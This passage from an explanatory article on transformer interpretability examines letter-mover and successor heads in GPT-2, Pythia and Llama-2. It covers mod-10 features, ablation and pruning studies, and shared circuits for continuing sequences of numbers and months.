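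They also measured how much head 10.10 adds to the score of each capital letter. In the failures with A and S, it consistently added the most to Q. They conclude that the model's weakness on these two letters comes mainly from this head's tendency to predict Q.

The size of the push towards Q is hard to interpret. The plot for individual letters has an axis from −20 to 40, while the plot of the heads' contributions uses a scale of less than one. If Q was the strongest rival and both plots used the same units, a large push for Q over A should appear as an equally large negative contribution. Perhaps only one of the plots includes the model's final normalisation, which shrinks all the contributions. Or the strongest rival may often have been another letter, in which case the push towards Q wouldn't explain the mistake. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-2 answered "Q".

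The attribution covers only prompts that the model gets wrong, so some components were bound to have negative contributions. A comparison with successful prompts would help. Head 10.10 promotes Q whether the right answer is A or S, so it may do so on every prompt, including those that the model gets right. If so, this is a constant bias, and something else must explain why A and S fail more often than other letters.

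If head 10.10 is responsible, its QK circuit might direct attention to the wrong word, or its OV circuit might boost Q even when the head attends to the correct word, which begins with A. The full OV circuit could help distinguish these two causes, but the original calculation covered only single capital letters, and "Amp" is a different token from " A". A new calculation would have to use the embeddings of whole words, preferably after MLP0.

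### Whether anyone has tested a repair

García-Carrasco and colleagues did not test a repair, which they leave to future work. They hope that locating a vulnerability will eventually let researchers fix it without retraining the model on adversarial examples or causing new problems elsewhere. They also didn't patch or ablate head 10.10 on the 1,000 failures, which would have shown whether the errors disappear without it. The attribution results can't show this, because other heads may compensate when 10.10 is removed.

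Removing head 10.10 entirely would be a poor repair, because the same study found that it is one of the most helpful heads on normal prompts. It might be better to remove only the part of its output that points towards Q. A researcher testing this change would have to count the A and S errors it fixes and the correct answers it breaks, and check for any effect on words that begin with Q.

The study's scope is also narrow. The search works only for single-token words, because changing the tokens of a two-token word independently could produce nonsense. It also covers only the third letter. The researchers argue that the first two would add nothing relevant, but their earlier work found that the letter movers depend more on position for the first letter, so the model could fail there for different reasons.

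The pruned model with two working heads comes closest to a repair. It made far fewer errors on the third letter than the full model, so heads that interfere with the answer may cause many of the mistakes. But the pruning prompts used two-token words, and García-Carrasco and colleagues didn't report the results by letter. The pruned model would also be of little use for other tasks.

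## Successor heads

A successor head attends to a token from an ordered sequence, such as "Monday", and raises the score of the next token in that sequence, "Tuesday", whereas a letter mover head raises the score of the letter it attends to. Gould, Ong and colleagues introduced the term in *Successor Heads* (2023), which appeared at ICLR in 2024, and found that a single successor head can handle numbers, months and days.

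Most of the detailed results on successor heads concern head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Researchers often classify successor heads as a GPT-2 topic, and GPT-2 small does have one, head 9.1. An earlier study of that head prompted the wider search.

### Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues used seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", one for each day of the week. GPT-2 small completes all seven correctly.

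The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to each head's output to show what that head contributed. Head 9.1 was the only head that ranked the right day above the other six on every prompt. It also promoted irrelevant tokens, and sometimes the right day without its leading space, so other components have to correct its output. Head 10.3 mostly promoted the day already in the prompt, "Monday" in this case.

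Head 9.1 writes the right answer even though its attention from the end of the prompt to the day averages only 0.21. Most of the rest goes to the start-of-text token. Forcing the head to attend only to the day made GPT-2 small more confident in the right answers than it normally is.

The word "tomorrow" seems to be part of what directs the head's attention. The researchers took the vector that the unembedding uses for " tomorrow" and added multiples of it to the residual stream after layer 8, just before head 9.1 reads it:

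| Multiple of the "tomorrow" vector | Attention from head 9.1 to the day |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.15 |
| 0 (normal) | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.75 |

This makes sense, because the model should move on to the next day only if the context requires it. But the account has no control with another word, such as "yesterday" or "table", so we can't tell how specific the effect is to "tomorrow". Adding 100 times the vector also outweighs everything else in the residual stream, so the smaller multiples are better evidence.

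Gould, Ho and colleagues then reduced the model to very few parts. They ran the day through only the embedding and MLP0, with layer 0's attention heads switched off. They passed the result to heads 9.1 and 10.3, forced both to attend only to the day, and unembedded the sum of their outputs. This got five of the seven days right. For Monday it predicted "Tuesday" without the leading space, and for Sunday the copied day's score was too high. Adding MLP9, which lowers the score of the day in the prompt, fixed both errors.

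The same setup also worked on the months of the year, which the researchers had not used to design it. It failed only on July, where it predicted " Aug". For the numbers 1 to 100, a similar setup got 83 prompts right, while the full model did badly even on the first ten. GPT-2 small therefore contains a mapping from one number to the next that it doesn't always use.

These results show that head 9.1's OV circuit can produce the next item when the head's attention is forced onto one token, but not how the full model determines which token the head attends to. With its attention fixed, the head just multiplies that token's vector by a single matrix, W_OV. The researchers ended by asking how one matrix could turn Monday into Tuesday, March into April and 41 into 42, a question *Successor Heads* tries to answer.

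### The successor score

To find such heads in other models, Gould, Ong and colleagues needed a measure that didn't depend on a particular prompt. They used the full OV circuit, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did for the letter movers, but started from the output of MLP0 instead of the raw embedding. The embedding e_t of a token t, such as "Monday", passes through MLP0, one head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for each possible next token:

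W_U W_OV MLP0(e_t).

The test tokens come from eight ordered sequences: numerals, number words, ordinal words such as "first", days, months, shortened days, shortened months, and letters. The **successor score** of a head is the share of these tokens for which the successor gets the highest score:

successor score = (tokens whose successor comes out on top) / (all tokens tested).

If the test covered only the seven days and the head failed only on Sunday, its score would be 6/7, or 86 percent. A head counts as a successor head if it gets more than half of the tokens right.

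The score measures what a head would write if it attended only to one token, so a head could score well without ever attending to a number in real text. The score also doesn't account for the size of the output, so a head could rank "Tuesday" first by a margin too small to change the model's prediction.

Because the score is a share of tokens, long sequences also count for more than short ones. A head that handled the numerals well could fail on every day of the week and its score would drop very little, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the head works on all eight sequences.

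The cutoff of one half is a convention. A model with two heads that each handle 45 percent of the tokens would have no successor head by this definition, even if together they covered almost all of them. The score can identify a single head that handles most of the tokens, but a model without one may still have the ability.

### Which models have a successor head

Gould, Ong and colleagues found heads above the cutoff in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This range is unusual for circuit research, where most findings come from one model. The indirect object and acronym circuits, for example, are lists of particular heads in GPT-2 small, and there is no reason to expect the same list in other models. A successor score, however, can be computed for any transformer.

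Not every model has successor heads. GPT-2 Large has no head above the cutoff, although it is about six times the size of GPT-2 small and OpenAI trained it on the same kind of text. Several heads may share the work in GPT-2 Large, or feed-forward layers may do more of it. The score can't distinguish between these explanations because it tests heads one at a time and doesn't test any feed-forward layer after MLP0.

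*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) reports a successor score of 87.37 for head 9.1 in GPT-2 small. Lan, Torr and Barez used their own version of the measure and only the numerals from 1 to 97, so this score isn't comparable with the eight-sequence score. It agrees with the earlier finding that the head gets most numbers right when it attends to them.

Lan and colleagues also object that a successor head can't continue a sequence alone, because something else has to identify the sequence and direct the head to its latest member. They find head 9.1 in the larger circuits that GPT-2 small uses to continue numerals, number words and months.

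Another head in GPT-2 small, head 1.5, may be related. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) characterised heads by the features their outputs seem to contain, and labelled this one as showing "Succession or pairs related behavior". The label could mean that the head writes the next item or only that it responds to related ones. Lan and colleagues found that the head attends from numbers to other numbers and from months to other months, even when the numbers are out of order. This fits a head that recognises similar items better than one that increments them.

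### The mod-10 features

A head's OV matrix is linear and, in GPT-2 small, has rank at most 64, so it can't map each of hundreds of tokens to a separate answer independently. If one matrix is to increment "5", "fifth" and "May", its input vectors for those tokens should share a component that represents fifth place.

Gould, Ong and colleagues propose that MLP0 supplies this common part. In their account, its output for a token in a sequence is roughly the sum of two vectors:

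MLP0(e_t) ≈ v_place + v_sequence.

The first vector represents the token's place in its sequence, and the second represents the sequence itself. "Fifth" and "May" would share the first vector, while "fifth" and "sixth" would share the second. A head can then increment "fifth" and "May" in the same way, by changing the first vector and keeping the second.

The researchers found that the place vector mainly records the place's last digit, which is its value modulo 10. They call the directions for the ten digits **mod-10 features**, written f0 to f9. The feature f5 is active for "5", "15" and "25", and for words in fifth place such as "fifth".

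The three methods that led to these features all examine the output or neurons of MLP0, but they rest on different assumptions about how the model stores the information.

**Sparse autoencoder.** This is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector x from a limited number of learned directions d_i:

x ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i.

Here b is a constant vector, and training penalises the amounts a_i so that most are zero for any given token. Each direction should then represent something that recurs across tokens. The researchers trained an autoencoder of this kind on MLP0's outputs for tokens in ordered sequences. Some of its directions were active for tokens with the same last digit, although it was trained without labels that could have specified this grouping.

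A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from a model's internal vectors. This one identified a token's place in its sequence, modulo 10, from the output of MLP0. It was right for 94 of 102 tokens unseen in training (92 percent), while random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. Testing on unseen tokens matters because a classifier with enough dimensions can memorise the answers for its training tokens.

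The researchers also found individual neurons in MLP0 whose activation rises and falls with the last digit. These neurons make it less likely that the pattern comes from the researchers' methods, because a neuron is a fixed part of the network, while the autoencoder and the probe learn their own directions.

A pattern based on tens makes sense for numerals because going from 3 to 4, 13 to 14 and 23 to 24 involves the same change in the last digit, which a model can learn once and reuse. The vector must also carry information about the tens, because the successor of a number ending in 3 could be 4, 14 or 24. Numbers ending in 9 are harder still, because going from 29 to 30 changes both digits.

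### Replacing one digit with another

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and so can the autoencoder, because it was trained to describe MLP0's output, not how later heads use it. Gould, Ong and colleagues tested whether head 12.0 uses the features by editing the head's input vector.

Take the token "fifth". According to the theory,

MLP0("fifth") ≈ f5 + v_ordinal,

where v_ordinal represents the sequence "first", "second", "third" and so on. Now subtract f5 and add f7:

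MLP0("fifth") − f5 + f7 ≈ f7 + v_ordinal.

The result should resemble the vector for "seventh". When it passes through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, the highest score goes to "eighth".

The head's output was "eighth", so it treated the edited token as "seventh" and moved on by one. An output of "sixth" would have shown that the edit had no effect on the head's output, and "seventh" would have suggested that the head copied the new feature without incrementing it. The output also stayed an ordinal word, although the researchers had added f7 and nothing specific to ordinals. This supports the idea that place and sequence are separate parts of the vector.

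The method produced the expected output in 89 percent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53 percent for months, counting only cases in which the added digit is larger than the one it replaces. The edits failed for days and letters.

The result for months is well above chance, since a random guess would be right about 8 percent of the time, but the features leave nearly half of the cases unexplained. Part of the difficulty may be that there are more than ten months, so some share a last digit. January (1) shares one with November (11), and February (2) with December (12). This can't account for most of the failures, because the other eight months have unique last digits.

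People often write months as numbers, as in "5/12", so a model could learn to associate "May" with 5. They rarely number days of the week or letters this way, and neither sequence is related to the number ten. This may explain why the edits fail on days and letters, although *Successor Heads* doesn't establish it.

Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small can turn Monday into Tuesday, and days are the standard example of what a successor head does, so the failure on days is a limit of the explanation and not necessarily of the head. If mod-10 features don't control this behaviour, the model must represent the order of the days in some other way. The features therefore explain how a successor head increments numbers much better than how it handles sequences in general.

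### The bias towards larger numbers

The added digit must be larger because head 12.0 tends to favour tokens that come later in a sequence than its input, even when they aren't the immediate successor. For the input "5", for example, "8" tends to get a higher score than "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues call this a greater-than bias.

The bias helps with many texts because numbered lists, page numbers and date ranges usually go up, so when the next number is uncertain, a larger one is more likely to be right. But the bias also makes it difficult to edit a token towards a smaller digit. Suppose a researcher changes "seventh" into "fifth" by subtracting f7 and adding f5. The head should output "sixth", but if some other part of the vector still marks the token as "seventh", the bias will work against "sixth" because it comes before "seventh".

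The mod-10 features don't explain this bias. They distinguish between digits, but digits modulo 10 form a circle in which 9 leads back to 0, so they have no order from smaller to larger. To favour 8 over 2 after 5, the head needs some information about which numbers are larger. The edits replace one digit with another, so they may leave this information unchanged.

The 89 percent figure applies to upward changes, where the head's bias and the edit push in the same general direction. It doesn't show that researchers can replace any number in the twenties with any other and get the right successor that often. The bias may have contributed to some of the successes, although it wouldn't select the exact number on its own.

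### What head 12.0 does in ordinary text

The successor score and the digit edits both give the head a single token and bypass its QK circuit. To see what head 12.0 does when it chooses where to attend, Gould, Ong and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on natural text and measured the direct effect of removing each head. They then looked at the cases where head 12.0 mattered most and classified what it was doing:

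| Behaviour | Illustration | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | "4" as the next heading after "Chapter 3" | 43.4% |
| Acronyms | "U" after "Central Processing Unit (CP" | 23.8% |
| Greater-than | a later year after "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" | 18.9% |
| Other | | 14% |

Succession is the largest group but makes up less than half of these cases, so the successor score doesn't capture most of the head's behavior in them.

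A component is polysemantic if it has several apparently unrelated functions. The term usually describes single neurons that respond to a confusing mixture of inputs. Here the functions are easy to recognise, so *Successor Heads* calls this interpretable polysemanticity.

Succession and greater-than are closely related, and the bias towards larger numbers would produce both. The role in acronyms is more surprising, but a head's single OV matrix can do different things to different vectors. If number tokens and ordinary words lie in different directions, the matrix can turn "3" into "4" and "Unit" into "U" with little interference between the two. The QK circuit then determines which task the head performs, because it controls whether the head attends to a number or a word.

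The two jobs could conflict for single letters. In the alphabet, "U" should lead to "V", but when "U" is the first letter of a word that the tokenizer has split, it should lead to "U" again. This wouldn't often matter for common words, which are usually a single token. But in the GPT-2 acronym study, the capital letter at the start of every word was a separate token, so a head that turned each letter into the next one would have been wrong every time.

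This may be one reason why head 9.1 isn't among the eight heads of GPT-2 small's acronym circuit. Another possible reason is that its functions differ from those of head 12.0. The evidence for a mixture of succession and acronyms comes from one head in Pythia-1.4B, so other successor heads may not have it.

The percentages show what head 12.0 was doing when it was the most important head, but not how often it was the most important head when a text required succession. They could be the same whether the head accounted for nearly all such predictions or only a small share.

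A second experiment comes closer to answering that question. The researchers tested Pythia-1.4B on 64 prompts containing numbered lists, in which the model has to predict the next number. On every prompt, head 12.0 had the largest effect of any head. This test is harder than "1 2 3" because the head has to find the latest list number, which may be many tokens back, possibly with other numbers in between.

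Numbered lists are very regular text, so a consistent result on them doesn't guarantee the same result for a sentence such as "We left on Monday and arrived the next day, on". Measuring direct effects also misses any earlier head that determines which number head 12.0 attends to.

Still, the experiments on natural text partly address Lan and colleagues' complaint that the work considered only the head's own output, because they connect a mapping found in the weights to the whole model's predictions.

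### A replication at Anthropic

Ameisen and Batson (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, repeated the search in an unnamed 18-layer model. They describe the results in "Investigating successor heads", a short note in the September 2024 *Circuits Updates*. According to the introduction to those updates, readers should treat them like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

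They began with a test very similar to the successor score. Their sequences included Roman numerals as well as ordinary numerals, number words, letters, days and months. Like Gould, Ong and colleagues, they started from the representation after the first feed-forward layer, having noticed that it differs sharply from the raw embedding. They then compared scores only among tokens from these sequences.

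The best head gave the successor the highest score for about 80 percent of tokens, and the second-best head did so for about 60 percent. For "1", the best head's top choice was "2", but it also gave high scores to "two", "second" and "February", which hold the same place in other sequences, and to other numerals, such as "3" and "4". When the second-best head was wrong, it had mostly confused similar sequences, such as numerals and number words.

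The best head almost always lowered the scores of earlier items in the same sequence. Ameisen and Batson don't connect this with the greater-than bias, but it looks like the same effect in a different model. If the head lowers the scores of all earlier items, later items will have an advantage even when they aren't the immediate successor.

The pattern of mistakes led them to ask whether heads combine a few simpler functions. For each head, they had a table showing how strongly every sequence token promotes every other. With n tokens, the table has n² entries. They turned each table into one long row, stacked the rows for all the heads, and applied independent component analysis (ICA), which breaks data down into patterns that are as statistically independent as possible. Each head's table then becomes a weighted sum of the patterns:

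table of head h ≈ w_h1 P_1 + w_h2 P_2 + …

One pattern maps an item to its successor but only partly distinguishes between sequences, so that "1" leads to "2", "two" and "second". Another mostly repeats an item but sometimes confuses forms such as "Monday" and "Mon". Others promote or suppress a whole category of tokens, largely regardless of order.

An invented example shows how two incomplete patterns can produce a precise answer. Suppose that, after "1", the succession pattern adds 2 points each to "2", "two" and "February", and a category pattern adds 1 point to every numeral:

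| Token | Succession | Category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "two" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "February" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "3" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only "2" benefits from both, so it ranks highest. Ameisen and Batson consider this kind of division consistent with the claim that place and sequence are separate parts of a token's representation. The evidence is indirect, because they analysed the heads' output tables and didn't look for mod-10 features or repeat the digit edits.

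The heads with the highest successor scores also showed the succession pattern most strongly. Both results come from the same tables, so their agreement is limited evidence. Ablation provides a more independent check. Ameisen and Batson ran the model on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", mean-ablated one head at a time, and measured how much the score of the correct next item changed. The three best successor heads ranked first, third and fifth by this measure.

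Two of the five most important heads, ranked second and fourth, showed little of the succession pattern, so a search based only on the successor score would have missed them. They are in layers 3 and 5, while the three successor heads are in layers 10, 11 and 13. Ameisen and Batson suggest that these earlier heads may help the successor heads find the right token, or may supply information to later feed-forward layers. This supports Lan and colleagues' point that succession requires more than a successor head.

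They also tried attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate that Chandna and colleagues applied to edges. It identified the same top head as the other methods but otherwise agreed poorly with them. The researchers were surprised by this and don't explain it. The result is a reason to check at least some attribution estimates with real ablations.

Ameisen and Batson confirm that a model outside the three original families has heads that increment several kinds of sequence, and that these heads matter when the model continues such sequences. They don't test whether the heads also do other jobs, as was found in Pythia. They leave open whether the heads also work in lists, with years, or in prose such as "The next day, Tuesday".

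### Looking for the heads by where they attend

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) later tried to identify the heads responsible for succession using only their attention. Xu tested three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks.

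The prompts were 118 five-item sequences of days, months, ordinal words and numbers. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that best fitted a self-attention pattern, in which a token attends to itself. This pattern is a reasonable guess for successor heads when nothing separates the items, because the model then makes its prediction at the latest item, which is the one a successor head needs to read. Xu then mean-ablated the five heads together and compared the effect on accuracy with that of ablating ten random sets of five heads in the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

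| Model | Five selected heads | Five random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

In OLMo, removing the selected heads caused a drop of 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layers did nearly as much damage, so the drop alone doesn't show that the selected heads are essential. Many of them were in layer 0, where heads help to process the input for the rest of the model, so removing almost any head there can disrupt the task. In Pythia, the difference in damage between the selected and random heads was smaller than the variation among the random sets. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads did less damage than removing random ones, and the most damaging group to remove consisted of heads that attend to the previous token.

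Xu concludes that a task's associated attention pattern often fails to identify the heads that cause the behaviour, and that the important groups of heads differ between models. That seems right for this selection method, but it isn't evidence against successor heads, because Xu selected heads by where they attend and successor heads are defined by what they write. A head can attend from a token to itself and write something unrelated to the next item.

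The measurements also warrant caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in only 57 percent of indirect object prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 percent. The prompts are similar enough that the large difference needs an explanation. This discrepancy doesn't directly affect the succession results, which come from other models, but an independent check would be useful.

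A more direct test would be to calculate the successor score for every head in these three models. Researchers could then ablate the highest-scoring heads and compare the effects with the same random controls, on numbered lists as well as bare sequences. Pythia 1B would be a good place to start because it is in the same family as the model with head 12.0.

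## Continuing a sequence of numbers, number words or months

A successor head that attends to "April" raises the score of "May", but something has to direct its attention to "April" first. Take this prompt:

"Kyle was born in February. Lucy was born in March. Paul was born in April. Emma was born in"

To predict "May", GPT-2 small has to detect that the months are in order, find the latest one among the other words, and output the month after it. The order matters because "May" would be no better than any other guess if the months were in random order.

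Lan and Barez (2023), in *Discovering and Interpreting Shared Components for Sequence Continuation Tasks*, looked for the circuits that continue sequences of numerals, number words and months, and compared them. The paper first appeared as *Locating cross-task sequence continuation circuits in transformers*, and the published version is called *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. Some results changed between versions, including which task's circuit nearly contains another's.

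### An early sign of shared heads

L, Nanda and colleagues (2023), including Barez, had already suggested in a hackathon report, *One is 1*, that different sequences use the same heads. They corrupted each sequence by repeating an item, so that "1 2 3 4" became "1 2 3 3", then restored one head's clean activation at a time and measured how much of the logit difference came back.

| Sequence | Restored by head 9.1 | Restored by the best other head | Top ten heads in common with numerals |
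|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 0.21 | 0.06 | – |
| Number words | 0.30 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Months | 0.24 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Days | 0.29 | 0.15 | 8 |
| Letters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 4 |

Head 9.1, GPT-2 small's successor head, matters for all five kinds of sequence. The row for letters otherwise looks different, but it comes from only seven prompts because GPT-2 small completes few letter sequences correctly.

Head 9.1 helps with each sequence, but these figures don't show that it does the same thing in each. L and colleagues examined the head's output mainly on numerals, where it often promoted the next number or a later one. They also kept only the ten best heads for numerals and mean-ablated the rest, which preserved 65 percent of the logit difference on numerals and 88 percent on number words and months. They warn against relying on these scores. The averages for numerals came from the numbers 11 to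 20, also in increasing order, so the ablation didn't properly remove the information about order. L and colleagues say they did not find a faithful circuit.

### Prompts and pruning

Lan and Barez used items from 1 to 12 so that numbers and months would cover the same range. They put these items in sentences like the one about Kyle, making 1,536 prompts for each task. To corrupt a prompt, they replaced its items with random ones of the same kind, which removed the order, and left the other words unchanged. For example, "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4".

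They measured performance by the logit difference between the next item and the latest one. For the prompt about Kyle, this is

d = logit(May) − logit(April).

The performance score of a pruned model is its average d divided by the full model's.

The pruning is a simpler relative of automatic circuit discovery and removes whole components before it considers connections:

1. Start with all the heads and feed-forward layers.
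2. Go from the last layer to the first, replacing one component at a time with its average output on corrupted prompts.
3. If the score falls below 80 percent, put the component back. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Sweep from the first layer to the last in the same way, and keep alternating until a sweep removes nothing.
5. Use path patching to test the connections between the remaining components, again with a threshold of 80 percent.

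The resulting numerals circuit's score of 81 percent mostly reflects the chosen threshold, because the procedure keeps removing components until it can remove few more without the score falling below that threshold. Lan and Barez found that sweeping in a different order gave slightly different circuits, but the most important heads kept reappearing.

### The heads in each circuit

The numerals circuit has 14 heads, the number words circuit has 19 and the months circuit has 13. Eight heads appear in all three: 0.1, 4.4, 6.1, 6.6, 6.10, 7.11, 8.8 and 9.1. Three random sets of these sizes would share about 0.17 heads on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap.

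The table shows how many percentage points of the full model's performance are lost when one head is ablated. The number before each slash is for ablating the head in the pruned circuit, and the number after it is for ablating the head in the full model.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 / 5 | 79 / 92 | 52 / 30 |
| 4.4 | 33 / 13 | 34 / 52 | 73 / 54 |
| 7.11 | 42 / 47 | 45 / 62 | 45 / 47 |
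| 9.1 | 35 / 9 | 28 / 30 | 43 / 44 |
| 1.5 | 28 / 14 | 19 / 38 | not in the circuit / 13 |

Four heads therefore matter for all three tasks when only the circuit is left. In the full model, however, removing head 9.1 lowers performance on numerals by only 9 points, so GPT-2 small can continue numerals quite well without its successor head. Lan and Barez suggest that the model has backup routes for numerals, or that some of these heads are themselves backups that matter only when other components are missing. Head 7.11 is the only one of the four whose removal seriously harms performance on every task in the full model.

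### The proposed roles

Lan and Barez inferred most of the roles from where the heads attend. Heads 1.5 and 4.4 both attend from numbers to earlier numbers and from months to earlier months, but not from names to names. When a prompt combined months in order with numbers out of order, 4.4 attended only from months to months, while 1.5 also attended from numbers to numbers. Lan and Barez therefore call 1.5 a similar member detection head and 4.4 an adjacent member detection head.

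Head 4.4 could behave this way without detecting a whole sequence. Its QK circuit could match each item with the one that normally comes before it, such as "April" with "March". When several items in a row have such a match, the sequence is in order.

Head 7.11 mostly attends to the previous token, but from the end of the prompt it attends to several numbers, more strongly to recent ones. Lan and Barez think it passes information about the detected sequence to the final position. Head 9.1 then attends strongly to the latest number and promotes its successor.

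The importance of head 0.1 is harder to explain. In indirect object identification, it attends from a name to an earlier copy of the same name. No month occurs twice in the prompt about Kyle, but "was born in" occurs four times, so the head may be responding to the repeated wording rather than to the sequence.

Head 7.11 also seems to have a more general function. L and colleagues tested the repetitive prompt "A is A", in which nothing increases, and found that 7.11 and 8.11 still attended from the end of the prompt to earlier tokens. This was only one prompt, but results on decreasing sequences also suggest that 7.11 has a more general function. In the first version of their paper, Lan and Barez found that 7.11 was important for counting down as well as up, while 9.1 wasn't in the countdown circuit. They looked for a head that writes the previous number as reliably as 9.1 writes the next,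 but didn't find one. GPT-2 small also needed about eight numbers to count down confidently, but only four to count up.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects how useful these heads appear. In *One is 1*, restoring head 4.4 or 7.11 after changing "1 2 3 4" to "1 2 3 3" made numeral predictions slightly worse. That corruption leaves the first three numbers in order, so it is a poor test of heads that detect order. The prompts also contained only numbers, so the model did not have to pick the numbers out from other words.

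### What the feed-forward layers add

Two feed-forward layers, MLP0 and MLP9, matter more than most of the heads. Ablating MLP0 in the full model lowers performance by 63 percent on numerals, 96 percent on number words and 85 percent on months. Ablating MLP9 lowers it by 71, 84 and 84 percent. The paper's main text gives a drop of more than 90 percent for MLP9, which doesn't match its table. Ablating either MLP8 or MLP10 also lowers performance by more than 20 percent on every task.

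Lan and Barez applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer to see when the answer appears. One prompt starts with "Anne born in 2" and gives three more people the numbers 3, 4 and 5 before naming a fifth person. The top token is "5" after layer 8 and "6" after layer 9. The same switch from the latest item to the next one occurs in 1,531 of the 1,536 numeral prompts, 1,495 of the month prompts and 1,396 of the number word prompts.

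Head 9.1 and MLP9 are both in layer 9, so we can't tell from the timing which of them makes the switch. For numerals, ablation suggests that MLP9 contributes much more. But much of its measured contribution could come from lowering the latest item's logit, as Gould, Ho and colleagues found it does with days of the week. MLP9 could then be essential to the task without computing any successors. Measuring its effects on the logits of the latest item and its successor separately would settle this.

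Head 9.1 also doesn't always write the answer in the right form. When Lan and Barez unembedded its output for "5", "sixth" and "seventh" ranked above "6". For "March", the top five tokens were all ordinal words, including "fourth". The head seems to supply roughly the right position in a sequence, and other components have to convert that position into "April".

Some number word prompts show a similar delay. After "six seven eight nine", the top token is "10" at layer 9 and becomes "ten" only at layer 11. If the model often works this way, the number word circuit would need everything in the numeral circuit plus something that converts "10" to "ten", which would be consistent with its larger size.

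### Running one task on another task's circuit

A stricter test of sharing is to keep only the circuit found for one task and run a different task on it. The first version of the paper did this with circuits pruned to about 97 percent performance:

| Circuit found on | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 97% | 99% | 82% |
| Number words | 53% | 97% | 71% |
| Months | 17% | 71% | 97% |

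The numerals circuit works well on all three tasks, while the months circuit almost fails on numerals. Lan and Barez concluded at the time that the circuits for number words and months were nearly subsets of the numerals circuit.

The later version, which uses more prompts and an 80 percent threshold, reverses the relation between numerals and number words. Every head in the numerals circuit except 5.0 is also in the number words circuit. The numerals circuit keeps only 48 percent of performance on number words, while the number words circuit performs better on numerals than the numerals circuit does. The change in threshold may explain part of this, but the first version's 80 percent circuits didn't show the reversal. There, the numerals circuit kept 56 percent of performance on number words, and the number words circuit kept 35 percent on numerals. We therefore can't say which of the two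 tasks builds on the other.

The later results for months are also odd, because all three circuits score above 100 percent, with the numerals circuit at 114 percent. Pruning used average activations, while this comparison used activations sampled from corrupted prompts, so the ablation method may account for some of the gain. Lan and Barez point out that removing components that normally inhibit the answer can also raise the score.

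As a control, they ran all three tasks on the indirect object circuit. The logit difference was negative each time, so the last item given scored higher than the correct next one. Sequence continuation therefore needs particular heads that this circuit lacks. The heads common to all three sequence circuits aren't enough by themselves either. In the first version, they didn't exceed 60 percent on any task.

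### Llama-2 and word problems

Lan and Barez tested shared heads in GPT-2 small by removing them one at a time. Llama-2-7B, which has about 50 times as many parameters, was the only model in which they removed all of one task's components and measured the damage to other tasks. They also tested that model on tasks that don't involve sequences, with 50 prompts for each kind of arithmetic. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong.

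| Components removed | Single-digit addition | Single-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals set | 62% | 72% |
| Number words set | 46% | 46% |
| Months set | 92% | 74% |
| Random components | 15.6% | 12.4% |

Removing any of the three sets did far more damage than removing random components, so arithmetic in Llama-2 depends on some of the same parts as sequence continuation. Surprisingly, removing the months set hurt addition most. If each set were specific to its own kind of item, removing the numerals set should have hurt it most. The months set could also have had the largest effect because it was larger or contained heads with more general functions.

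Lan and Barez then removed three heads, 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17, and asked the model questions in ordinary language. The model normally answers that 26 days after August 19th is September 14th. Without the three heads it gave September 12th, while removing random components left the answer correct. Removing the three heads also changed its answer for nine months after August from May to November. The wrong answers were still a date and a month, so the removal seems to have affected how far the model counted but not the kind of answer it gave. These are individual examples and give little evidence of how often such errors occur.

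The model could complete only two of the Spanish number-word prompts tested. Removing either 16.0 or 20.17 stopped it from continuing "uno dos tres", but only removing the larger sets stopped it from continuing "seis siete ocho".

L and colleagues noticed that head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium looks much like head 9.1 in GPT-2 small, but they didn't investigate further.

### Shared heads and shared algorithms

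Two tasks can use the same head for different purposes. Head 8.11 is in the number words circuit and is also the main letter mover for acronyms, but this is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses one algorithm for both tasks. Overlap between the sequence circuits is better evidence of a shared algorithm because the tasks are so similar. However, if their prompts share sentence frames, some heads may appear in every circuit because they handle the frame. The pruning order could also add to the overlap, because the sweep reaches interchangeable heads in the same order for every task.

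Related tasks don't always share many components, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same ones for indirect object identification and for a question about the colours of objects. They note that this overlap isn't trivial, since the circuit for comparing years, for example, looks quite different. They also improved the model's answers on the colour task by making the inhibition heads suppress the wrong colours, which is evidence that these heads do a similar job in both tasks.

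Lan and Barez proposed a comparable test in the first version of their paper, in which a researcher would edit a head so that it produces the previous number instead of the next. If the months task uses the same algorithm, the edited model should answer with the previous month. If the task relies on the head in some other way, the edit should cause errors that don't follow this pattern. Lan and Barez left this experiment for future work.

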